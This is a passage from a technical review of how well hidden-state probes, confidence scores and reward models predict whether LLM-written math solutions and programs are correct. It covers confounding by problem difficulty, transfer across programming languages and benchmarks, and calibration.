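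When a study uses one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is zero, and the AUROC can't show whether the probe detects anything about the attempt itself. Zhang and colleagues' AIME test set has about eleven answers per question on average, but probably only a few percent of the pairs share a question. Their AUROC of 0.81 for the logic-puzzle probe therefore mostly measures how well the probe separates questions.

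Problem difficulty alone can produce AUROCs this high. Bulut scored each of 192,315 published DeepSeek-R1 attempts using only the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. These scores had an AUROC of 0.87, even though most problems had only one other attempt.

Bulut also reconstructed an earlier result in which a probe predicted success from the first four tokens of reasoning. On 128 MATH problems, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.85. When attempts were compared only with others at the same problem, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, across the 22 problems where R1-Qwen-7B had enough right and wrong attempts. By the 32nd token, even the pooled AUROC had dropped to about 0.56. Bulut thinks the early hidden states still carry information about the question, and that this information fades as the solver writes. He predicts that Zhang and colleagues' results would also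 shrink substantially in a comparison within problems, though their probes read the solver's states at an answer, where there is more to detect about success.

There is some evidence that a model's internal states carry information about the particular attempt, not just the question. Kirin's probe read a small model's internal states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt at the same logic question, it scored the right attempt higher 74 percent of the time. On GSM8K, the model made too few mistakes to give a clear result. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well on the logic questions, so the text itself contained much of the signal.

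Developers can control for problem difficulty in training as well as in testing. For code, one method that Campos and colleagues tested uses only the differences between the hidden states of passing and failing programs for the same problem.

Probes seem to pick up much the same difficulty signal in different models. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes a probe, fitted on 497 competition and olympiad problems, that predicts how long a model will reason about a problem. The probe's readings in four models ranked problems almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.93, and surface features of the text explained about half of the variation. Pushing one model's hidden states along the probe's direction didn't change how long the model reasoned, which suggests that the model doesn't use that direction to set the length of its reasoning.

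Even a probe that detects something about the answer may be detecting the solver's confidence rather than the answer's correctness. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports that probes for valid reasoning were accurate on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on, but fell to chance or below on cases that had fooled the model.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on hard mathematics. Its probes for two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were well calibrated on new problems from the same sources and had an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the solver backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78.

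Subhnil and colleagues then sorted the wrong solutions by sampling continuations from many points in each. In some, the solver had almost no chance of success from the start. In others, it had a chance until one step ruined the solution. In the rest, which they call near misses, it could still have succeeded at every point they checked. For the larger model, the probe gave a final score of at least 0.5 to 47 percent of the near misses, 81 percent of the solutions ruined by one step, and nearly the same share of the hopeless ones. Some of the hopeless cases may be problems with a faulty reference answer, where the solver's confidence was justified.

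The probe could be calibrated overall despite these errors because most solutions in the test were right. On a harder set, where the solver fails on more problems, errors like these would make up a larger share of the scores, and the probabilities would be too high.

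## Code correctness predictors in new languages and benchmarks

Code allows a cleaner test of distribution shift than mathematics, because researchers can change the programming language and keep the problems the same. Campos and colleagues trained correctness predictors on programs in one language and tested them on another, using 454 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java. They also trained predictors on LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench, and vice versa. They split the data by problem, so no test problem appeared in training in any language. The predictors usually still ranked programs better than chance, but they lost much of their advantage over a simpler signal, the probability the solver assigns to its own program being correct.

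### Judging programs and judging verdicts

The solvers were Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open coding model, and GPT-OSS-20B. Each solver wrote ten programs per problem, then reread each program and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether it was correct. Campos and colleagues call this answer the verdict. Their predictors separately targeted whether the program passes its tests and whether the verdict is right. These can differ, for example when a solver answers "No" for a program that fails its tests, which makes the verdict right.

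Predicting the second target would be useful because both solvers judged their own programs poorly, with balanced accuracy between 57 and 74 percent on passing and failing programs. GPT-OSS had to answer without reasoning first. When the researchers let it reason on a sample of 498 programs, its balanced accuracy rose from 62 to 68 percent, and it typically used 1,100 tokens per program.

Five predictors scored individual programs:

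- Confidence is the probability the solver gives to "Yes", or to whichever answer it chose when the target is the verdict. Only one setting, a temperature, has to be fitted.
- The full probe is a logistic regression on the solver's hidden state just before it answers.
- The difference direction comes from pairs of passing and failing programs for the same problem. The researchers subtract one hidden state from the other, find the main direction of these differences, and score a new program by its position along that direction.
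- The subspace probe is a logistic regression on six numbers taken from the hidden state. (Campos and colleagues call it a value probe.)
- Counterfactual simulation copies the same six numbers into the solver's runs on 16 other programs and measures how strongly they push those runs towards "Yes" or towards the original verdict.

The six numbers come from a search for the part of the hidden state that controls whether the solver accepts a program. Suppose the solver accepts program A and rejects program B. The researchers copy part of the hidden state from the run on B into the run on A and let that run continue. If the solver now rejects A, the copied part controls its answer. The search looks for six dimensions that change the answer in this way across many pairs of programs. Earlier research on questions in ordinary language had found that predictors built this way performed well on unfamiliar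 data.

### A change of programming language

The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether a program passes its tests. "Same language" is an average over the three languages, and "new language" is an average over the six ways of training on one and testing on another.

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | GPT-OSS, same language | GPT-OSS, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
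| Confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Full probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| Difference direction | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| Subspace probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.710 |

The full probe is the best predictor in a familiar language for both solvers, but its score drops by 0.088 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.166 for GPT-OSS in a new language. For Qwen3-Coder, the other three trained predictors still significantly outperform confidence in a new language, by about 0.05, while the full probe's lead of 0.035 is no longer significant. For GPT-OSS, no trained predictor is significantly better than confidence in a new language.

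Confidence is stable largely because both columns average over the same three test languages and training changes only a temperature, so the two averages should nearly match. Its AUROC still varies by language. When the target was Qwen3-Coder's verdict, it was about 0.61 on Python programs and 0.69 on Java programs.

Locating the subspace of the hidden state that controls the verdict helped only for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts in a new language. There, the full probe's score fell from 0.761 to 0.668, while the subspace probe's fell only from 0.758 to 0.728. The subspace probe beat the best alternative for each pair of languages by 0.042 on average (95% interval 0.021 to 0.063). The choice of dimensions mattered, since probes on six random dimensions scored only 0.48 to 0.61. For GPT-OSS's verdicts, neither method based on the subspace was significantly better than the alternatives. When the target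 was the program itself, the subspace probe had no advantage for Qwen3-Coder and was significantly worse than the best alternative for GPT-OSS.

How strongly the six numbers controlled the verdict was also a poor guide to how well they predicted whether it was right. In some layers of GPT-OSS, swapping them produced the intended verdict more than 90 percent of the time, yet a probe on them predicted correctness no better than a probe on random dimensions. Numbers that determine a solver's answer need not contain information about whether the answer is correct.

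### From contest problems to library tasks

Changing the benchmark changes the kind of work as well as its difficulty, since BigCodeBench tasks depend on calling software libraries correctly. The next table again gives the AUROC for predicting whether the program passes. It is fairest to compare predictors tested on the same benchmark, because passing is harder to predict on BigCodeBench, even for predictors trained on it.

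| Solver and predictor | Tested on LiveCodeBench, trained there | Tested on LiveCodeBench, trained on BigCodeBench | Tested on BigCodeBench, trained there | Tested on BigCodeBench, trained on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.648 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3-Coder, full probe | 0.844 | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3-Coder, subspace probe | 0.838 | 0.815 | 0.664 | 0.642 |
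| GPT-OSS, confidence | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| GPT-OSS, full probe | 0.793 | 0.690 | 0.649 | 0.575 |
| GPT-OSS, subspace probe | 0.803 | 0.712 | 0.652 | 0.638 |

Campos and colleagues conclude that predictors of program correctness transfer between the benchmarks, and all of them stay above chance, but none beats confidence by more than 0.01 in either direction. That margin is smaller than the differences of up to 0.02 they saw when rerunning the same experiment on different machines. The full probe for Qwen3-Coder loses 0.147 on LiveCodeBench when trained on BigCodeBench, which leaves it well below confidence. A developer without labels from the new benchmark would therefore have gained nothing from training a predictor.

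Predictors of the verdict transferred much worse. For GPT-OSS, the full probe had an AUROC of 0.829 on LiveCodeBench, the highest for either solver on that benchmark, but only 0.478 when transferred to BigCodeBench, slightly below chance. For Qwen3-Coder, all three trained predictors fell to between 0.45 and 0.49 when transferred from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench. In the other direction, its subspace probe reached 0.695 and its full probe 0.516.

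Pass rates can account for the collapse of the GPT-OSS probe on BigCodeBench. On LiveCodeBench, 80 percent of the model's programs passed, but the model answered "Yes", judging the program correct, for only 45 percent of them. These rates and the model's balanced accuracy imply that a "Yes" was right 89 percent of the time and a "No" only 27 percent. Trusting every "Yes" and distrusting every "No" would therefore give an AUROC of 0.81, nearly as high as the probe's. On BigCodeBench, where 46 percent of programs passed, a "Yes" was right 59 percent of the time and a "No" 64 percent, so the same rule would score 0.47. Both scores are so close to the probe's that it may have learned little beyond which answer to trust on LiveCodeBench.

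### Recognising hard problems

As in mathematics, a predictor can raise its AUROC across many pooled problems by recognising which problems the solver tends to get right. Campos and colleagues therefore also calculated AUROC from pairs of programs for the same problem. In a new language, this within-problem AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.64 for every predictor and both solvers, compared with a pooled AUROC of 0.67 to 0.81.

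To see how much a predictor could learn from the problem alone, the researchers fitted the full probe to hidden states at three points: after the solver had read the problem and before it wrote any code, at the last token of its program, and just before its verdict. Each cell gives the pooled AUROC, then the within-problem AUROC. Some figures for the probe at the verdict are slightly higher than in the main comparison, and some are slightly lower.

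| Point at which the probe reads the solver | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | GPT-OSS, same language | GPT-OSS, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any code | 0.891, 0.514 | 0.755, 0.531 | 0.720, 0.524 | 0.669, 0.478 |
| End of the program | 0.895, 0.620 | 0.795, 0.627 | 0.864, 0.781 | 0.673, 0.623 |
| Just before the verdict | 0.886, 0.553 | 0.779, 0.540 | 0.851, 0.772 | 0.704, 0.609 |

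For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem has almost the same pooled AUROC as one given the program, though it can't distinguish between programs for the same problem. By contrast, GPT-OSS probes can also separate right programs from wrong ones for the same problem in a familiar language, with a within-problem AUROC near 0.78. Most of that ability disappears in a new language, so much of what the probes learned about the programs was specific to the language.

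*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) reports a similarly strong signal in a smaller solver, Qwen3-4B. On 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, a probe that read only the prompt predicted whether the first attempt would pass with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, since longer problem statements tend to describe harder tasks. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every dimension of the hidden state, the probe still reached 0.842. The tasks range from easy to hard, so the remaining signal may mostly reflect task difficulty.

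Difficulty is even harder to separate from correctness with coding agents, which edit a project over many steps and run its tests as they go. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained probes to predict whether an agent's current version of a program would pass the full test suite. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.83, and they report that the probes work on a second benchmark without retraining. When they retrained the probes on shuffled labels, the AUROC fell to 0.5. This rules out that the probes merely fit noise, but they could still be recognising easy tasks. An agent may also have just read its own test results, so its hidden state could record those results instead of a judgement about the code.

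Campos and colleagues recommend using code correctness predictors to decide which problems need a closer check, but advise against using them to choose among programs for the same problem. Even the best of them would often pick the wrong program in best-of-N selection in an unfamiliar language.

### Reward models that rank code

Developers who want to choose between programs often train a reward model on pairs instead. In each pair one program is better than the other, and training raises the probability

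$$\Pr(c^+ \text{ is better than } c^-)=\sigma\big(r(c^+)-r(c^-)\big),$$

where $r$ is the model's score and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to the scores of all programs for one problem changes nothing. The scores are therefore not success probabilities, and their calibration can't be measured until someone maps them to probabilities. On the other hand, when both programs in a pair answer the same problem, recognising an easy problem doesn't help the model at all.

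*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested how well such models transfer between languages by training an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 pairs at a time. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the model preferred the better program.

| Training pairs | Python | JavaScript | Java | Go | C | C++ | C# |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python only | 86.0 | 83.4 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 69.5 |
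| Java only | 81.4 | 82.1 | 87.9 | 75.4 | 80.3 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| All languages | 85.2 | 83.6 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 84.6 | 83.6 | 82.9 |

The Python-only model is 16 points worse on C++ than on Python, although Paul and colleagues describe the differences between languages as small. The model does well on JavaScript, which like Python doesn't require the programmer to declare types, and poorly on languages that check types before the program runs. The model trained on the same number of pairs from all the languages has almost no such gap. It is less than one point worse than the Python-only model on Python and almost 14 points better on C++.

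The pairs cover speed, memory use, readability and security as well as correctness, and nearly a third of the C++ test pairs compare a slower program with a faster one. A model trained only on Python may be worse at judging the speed of C++ programs than at spotting errors in them.

In *CODESCALER*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model purely on correctness and tested it by best-of-8 selection on HumanEval-X, which has the same short exercises in five languages. Selection raised the share of solved problems by 4.1 points in Python, more in C++ (5.2) and Java (8.0), and less in Go (3.6) and JavaScript (1.2). But a general-purpose reward model used for comparison did nearly as well, trailing in any language by at most 1.9 points, or about three of the 164 exercises.

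Zhu and colleagues also call their model's scores "well-calibrated", but their evidence concerns ranking. The model scored a correct program above an incorrect one 87.9 percent of the time, and the highest-scoring program in a group was correct about 80 percent of the time. The average score was 10.9 for correct programs and 3.8 for incorrect ones, but these averages do not establish how likely a program with a score of 8 is to pass.

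### How pass rates shift the probabilities

Campos and colleagues measured only ranking, but their pass rates show how much too high or too low a predictor's scores could be. The next table uses the base-rate correction to calculate what a score of 0.7 would mean after each change, assuming the score was calibrated before the change and only the pass rate is different.

| Solver | Change | Pass rate before and after | A score of 0.7 would mean |
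|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Python to C++ | 41.7%, 24.0% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Python to Java | 41.7%, 37.5% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-Coder | C++ to Python | 24.0%, 41.7% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-Coder | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 55.3%, 40.2% | 0.56 |
| GPT-OSS | Python to C++ | 76.8%, 68.4% | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS | Python to Java | 76.8%, 59.8% | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 80.4%, 45.8% | 0.32 |

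C++ is the hardest of the three languages for Qwen3-Coder, while Java is the hardest for GPT-OSS, so a correction for one solver can't be reused for the other. Errors in practice are probably larger for high scores, because the fall in AUROC means a high score is also weaker evidence in a new language.

Campos and colleagues trained the full probe on equal numbers of passing and failing programs, which suits a base rate of 50 percent. Its raw scores would therefore need correcting before being read as probabilities, even in the language it was trained on. For Qwen3-Coder, whose programs pass less than half the time, the scores would be too high. By the same calculation, a raw score of 0.7 would correspond to a pass probability of about 0.63 in Python and 0.42 in C++. For GPT-OSS, whose programs pass more than half the time, the scores would be too low, and 0.7 would correspond to about 0.89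 in Python.

### Measured calibration by language and complexity

A predictor can be calibrated over all programs but badly miscalibrated within each language, if scores that are too high in one language cancel scores that are too low in another. Multicalibration requires scores to match pass rates within every group in a chosen set, such as each language and each level of complexity. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models' answers, and *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) applied it to code.

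Their starting score was very simple: the geometric mean of the probabilities the solver gave to the tokens it wrote. For a group $g$, they sorted the scores into 20 bins and calculated

$$\text{error}(g)=\sum_{m}\Pr(m\mid g)\,(\bar y_{g,m}-\bar p_{g,m})^2,$$

where $\Pr(m\mid g)$ is the share of the group's programs in bin $m$, $\bar y_{g,m}$ is their pass rate and $\bar p_{g,m}$ their average score. The table gives the square root of this error for Qwen3-Coder on McEval, a benchmark with 40 languages, so each figure is a typical gap between score and pass rate. The second column follows Platt scaling, which fits one S-shaped curve to all programs together. The third follows a method that corrects groups separately.

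| Group | Raw score | One curve for all programs | Corrected by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Medium complexity | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| High complexity | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Python | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Lua | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Rust | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The raw error more than doubles from low to high complexity. A single curve removes most of the error for programs of low and medium complexity but leaves a gap of 0.22 for the most complex ones. The limits of a single curve are even clearer in Rust. The raw gap of 0.75 means the solver wrote Rust with high token probabilities, but the programs nearly always failed. The curve lowered these scores, but it also had to fit the other 39 languages, so a gap of 0.50 remained.

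The group method works as follows:

1. Sort the programs into overlapping groups by language, length and complexity.
2. Find the group and range of scores that contribute most to the total error.
3. Fit a small correction to those programs alone.
4. Repeat until the Brier score on separate validation programs stops improving or the next group is too small.

The last step guards against overfitting. A simpler version without it shifted each bin by a constant. This version often did worse than a single curve, and it did worse than always predicting the base rate on six of the eight combinations of solver and benchmark. McEval has only about 43 problems per language, so some of the remaining error in the language rows may be noise.

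The largest improvement in the study was for GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench, where group corrections raised the skill score from 0.19 with one curve to 0.76. This improvement has little to do with calibration on difficult problems, because the solver failed mainly by producing no usable code, and 91 percent of the programs it did produce passed. The length groups can presumably identify an empty answer. If about half of all answers passed, knowing only whether an answer contained code would give a skill score of about 0.8. The results for Qwen3-Coder are better evidence. With empty answers removed, its skill score rose from 0.28 with a method that ignores groups to 0.42 with group corrections.

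In tests on McEval, grouping programs by language was the most useful single grouping, and grouping them by complexity was the least useful. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges split their data by problem and kept all translations of a problem together, so programs in every language were available for calibration. Their results show how much a developer can gain from labelled programs in each language, but their method offers no correction for a language without labelled programs.

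Different users may also need different corrections. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* reports on more than 24 million interactions with code suggestions in several languages. Fitting one Platt curve for all developers did not consistently make confidence more useful, but fitting a curve for each developer could help when there was enough data. The curves estimated how likely a developer was to accept a suggestion, which may depend on taste and habit as well as correctness.

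### Errors in single lines

A program usually fails because of a few lines, and a developer reviewing it would like to know which. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) estimated the probability that each line is right. They had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs, asked stronger models to repair the failures with as few changes as possible, and counted a line as wrong if the smallest successful repair changed it. Their four problem sets range from short exercises (HumanEval+ and MBPP+) through LiveCodeBench to functions from popular GitHub projects (RepoCod).

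The researchers first tried a score that needs no training, which is the lowest probability the solver gave to any token in the line. The pass rates in the table exclude failed programs that they couldn't repair.

| Problem set | GPT-4o, programs that pass | ECE | AUROC | Qwen2.5-Coder, programs that pass | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 85% | 0.04 | 0.70 | 69% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
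| MBPP+ | 77% | 0.19 | 0.60 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| LiveCodeBench | 55% | 0.26 | 0.59 | 34% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| RepoCod | 25% | 0.54 | 0.63 | 16% | 0.67 | 0.58 |

From the easiest set to the hardest, the ECE rises from 0.04 to 0.54 for GPT-4o and from 0.16 to 0.67 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The AUROC changes little, but it is already low on the easiest set and has little room to fall. When GPT-4o instead states a probability for each line in words, its ECE rises from 0.04 to 0.49 and its AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.63.

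Gros and Devanbu also trained probes on the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter model. For programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder, a probe trained and tested on a mixture of all four sets had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.83. When they instead trained on three sets and tested on the fourth, the AUROC was 0.78 on HumanEval+, 0.72 on both MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench, and 0.57 on RepoCod. The ECE ranged from 0.04 to 0.16. Part of the fall in AUROC may be because a probe tested on the mixture also gains from identifying which set a program belongs to.

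Fitting a new curve to RepoCod labels brought the probe's ECE to nearly zero, but its skill score was only 0.01. The probabilities were then right on average but almost useless for finding the faulty lines.

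## Scorers trained on mathematics and applied to code

*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a process reward model (PRM) trained on mathematics can choose between programs about as well as one trained on code. This is surprising, because Campos and colleagues' probes did much worse when moved from one coding benchmark to another. However, the result concerns only ranking, and two 2026 studies that measured calibration in both domains found that confidence learned on mathematics was often badly wrong on code.

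### Choosing among eight programs

Chen and colleagues trained both PRMs from Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model, to predict whether each step is correct. For the mathematics PRM, they merged Lightman and colleagues' human step labels with the automatic Math-Shepherd labels, kept only the steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error, and trained on a sample of 400,000. For the code PRM, a language model wrote reasoning and programs for problems from three programming collections, and a language model labelled the steps.

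The two Qwen2.5-Coder solvers wrote eight programs for each test problem, and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote four. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by a single program and by the program each PRM scored highest.

| Solver | Program chosen | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Single attempt | 81.1 | 72.2 | 14.2 | 49.0 |
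| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | By mathematics PRM | 86.0 | 77.3 | 22.6 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | By code PRM | 84.2 | 78.6 | 18.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Single attempt | 82.9 | 77.0 | 25.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | By mathematics PRM | 91.5 | 78.8 | 30.3 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | By code PRM | 89.0 | 78.4 | 29.7 | 60.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Single attempt | 84.8 | 70.9 | 36.1 | 54.3 |
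| QwQ-32B-Preview | By mathematics PRM | 89.6 | 76.2 | 41.9 | 54.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | By code PRM | 86.0 | 79.6 | 41.9 | 53.1 |

The mathematics PRM is ahead in eight of the twelve comparisons, tied in two, and behind in two, both on MBPP+. Many of the gaps are small. For example, the 7B solver's 1.8-point gap on HumanEval+ amounts to three exercises.

These results do not show that a score of 0.8 means the same in mathematics and in code, because a PRM that halved all its scores on code would select the same programs. The score may not even mean the same on two coding benchmarks, since the 7B solver passes 81 percent of HumanEval+ and 14 percent of LiveCodeBench. If 80 percent of the programs scored 0.8 on HumanEval+ were correct and only the base rate changed, 13 percent of the programs with that score on LiveCodeBench would be correct.

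### Rival explanations

Chen and colleagues suggest that the PRM prefers similar reasoning patterns in both domains. To test this, they estimated how strongly each weight of a reference model affects its output on a given response, then compared these estimates between mathematics and code responses. The similarity was 26.75 for unselected responses and 30.95 when a PRM had selected the responses in both domains.

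But selecting on one side alone also raised the similarity, to 29.07 for mathematics and 29.42 for code. Adding both increases to the baseline gives 31.74, so selecting on both sides produced no resemblance beyond the two separate effects. The same pattern could arise if selection only removed odd or broken responses. A better comparison would use randomly chosen correct responses, since correct solutions may resemble one another however they are selected.

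A simpler explanation is that Qwen2.5-72B already knows how to program, and training on mathematics labels only teaches it to report errors it can already recognise. Research on solvers makes this plausible. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that a solver's HumanEval score rose by 24.4 points after reinforcement learning on mathematics with almost no programming prompts, and by 23.8 points after training on chat. Neither kind of training could have taught much programming, so the solver probably had most of the ability already.

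The starting model matters for PRMs too. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs on the same data from 14 academic subjects. The one built on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics did worse than the one built on a general Llama model, which they attribute to the Qwen model's weaker general knowledge. Training a model to judge steps in one domain does not always transfer to another. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), training on 20,000 examples of synthetic symbolic reasoning raised a model's average F1 on ProcessBench's mathematics problems only from 0.04 to 0.19.

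Alternatively, the mathematics PRM may be scoring the written reasoning that accompanies a program and largely ignoring the code. If a general ability to score reasoning were enough, the same kind of PRM should also help in law or history. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 16 solutions to each of about 2,000 college-level multiple-choice questions. Weighted voting with a Qwen mathematics PRM beat majority voting by 4.8 points in mathematics, 2.9 in physics and 2.0 in chemistry, but by only 0.4 in law and 0.2 in history. However, reasoning about code may be closer to mathematics than legal reasoning is, so scoring programs without the written reasoning would be a more direct test.

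The code PRM may also be a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues describe the agreement filter only for the mathematics data, where it produced a better PRM than either original dataset at the same size. Labels from a single language model can be poor. When Zeng and colleagues checked a sample of their own automatic labels, they agreed with 83 percent of the "correct" verdicts and 70 percent of the "incorrect" ones. Without the reference answer and the definitions of a good and a bad step in the prompt, agreement fell to 7 and 62 percent. If the code labels had similar problems, the near-tie would be stronger evidence of poor labels than of transfer.

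These explanations are compatible, and the base model's knowledge and the label quality could together account for the whole result. Training on several domains might then produce a better PRM than either of Chen and colleagues'. In *VersaPRM*, training on a random sample from 14 subjects produced a better PRM than training on the same amount of mathematics alone, even for mathematics questions. That dataset contains no programming tasks, so it does not show whether code labels improve the scoring of mathematics, or the reverse.

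### From code to mathematics

The reverse transfer, from code to mathematics, also seems to work for ranking, but the tests are not demanding. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on pairs of written reasoning for coding problems, in which a language model had improved or deliberately damaged one version. On mathematics pairs from RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the 7-billion-parameter version preferred the better solution 99.8 percent of the time, up from 65.8 percent before training. On 219 carefully checked pairs of reasoning about LiveCodeBench problems, it scored only 62.6 percent. The mathematics test was probably easy, since the model did so much better on it than on code, its training domain.

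They then used the same scorer as a reward while training a mathematics solver. Compared with a solver rewarded only for correct answers, this one had the same accuracy on MATH500, 83.0 percent, and answered ten of the 30 AIME 2024 questions correctly instead of eight. The training added the scorer's reward only when the final answer was right, so the scorer never had to separate right answers from wrong ones.

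Zhu and colleagues report a smaller gain for their code-trained reward model, which correctly ranked 79.9 percent of the mathematics pairs in another benchmark, compared with 75.0 percent for a general-purpose reward model. Both code-trained models learned from pairs, so neither result concerns calibration.

### What differs between the domains

In mathematics, a step is usually a line or short paragraph that a reader can check against what came before. Code has no agreed equivalent. *ReCode* mentions a PRM that scores single lines, while FunPRM, cited in *SPRM* (2026), treats each function as a step. If every step gets 0.95 and the scores are multiplied, a program gets 0.86 when divided into three functions and 0.21 when divided into thirty lines. Taking the lowest step score avoids this problem, but a single line may still be impossible to judge until later lines use it.

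The checks are also stricter for code, where a single unusual input can make a program fail. In an example from *ReCode*, a program for recognising perfect squares passed the basic tests but failed the stricter ones because its reasoning did not account for negative numbers. A program can also fail because of a missing import, even when the reasoning behind it is sound. A PRM that has learned to judge reasoning will overrate such programs, since mathematics solutions rarely contain comparable errors.

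Base rates also differ between mathematics and code, but they vary as much within each domain. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of Qwen3-8B before any further training. The model scored 82 percent on MATH500 but 14 to 24 percent on three years of the AIME. On code, it scored 83 percent on HumanEval+ but 33 to 35 percent on two versions of LiveCodeBench. A developer who knows only that a problem is about code therefore has little basis for correcting a score.

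### Whether 0.8 keeps its meaning

Fan, Gao and colleagues also measured how calibration changes between the domains, using a solver's stated confidence in its own answers instead of a separate PRM's scores. One of the training methods they compared, RLCR, gives each answer the reward

$$a-(\hat q-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat q$ is the confidence the solver states after answering. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics and another on code, then tested both on code. DeepCoder is the source of the code training problems.

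| Test set | Pass rate, mathematics-trained | ECE, mathematics-trained | ECE, code-trained | AUROC, mathematics-trained | AUROC, code-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 39% | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| HumanEval+ | 86% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 40% | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37% | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

On DeepCoder, the mathematics-trained copy ranks programs nearly as well as the code-trained copy does, but its ECE is six times as high. Its Brier score is 0.28, worse than the 0.24 it would get by assigning every program a 39 percent chance of being correct. The logic-puzzle probe also ranked answers well on the AIME but was poorly calibrated.

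The HumanEval+ exception suggests that the change in base rate causes a large part of the miscalibration. The mathematics-trained copy solved 82 percent of test problems from its own training source and 86 percent on HumanEval+, where it is better calibrated than the code-trained copy. It solved 40 percent or less on the other three sets. If a confidence of 0.8 were accurate on the mathematics problems and only the base rate changed, solutions given that confidence on DeepCoder would be correct about 36 percent of the time.

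The base rate explains less about transfer from code to mathematics. The code-trained copy passed 45 percent of DeepCoder problems and solved 70 percent of the problems from the mathematics source. If its confidence had stayed near its pass rate on code, it would have been clearly too low on the mathematics problems, but its ECE there was only 0.03. On the AIME, its ECE was between 0.25 and 0.33. After training, the two copies also differ in how they solve problems, so comparing them does not isolate the effect on confidence.

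Two other methods were also less well calibrated on code when trained on mathematics instead of code. DCPO, from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), rewards the answer and the confidence separately, and its ECE rose from 0.15 to 0.33. Fan, Gao and colleagues' own method, CREDO, reads the confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens. Its ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.14, the smallest of the three increases.

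Scores can also be far too low when the scorer is applied to code. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, trained a probe to predict, before a solver answered a mathematics problem, whether the answer would be correct. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 solver, the probe's ECE was 0.03 on MATH500 and 0.70 on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. The solver passed 75 percent of the MBPP tasks, so the probe's average score was probably around 0.05. Ranking also got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.82 to 0.64.

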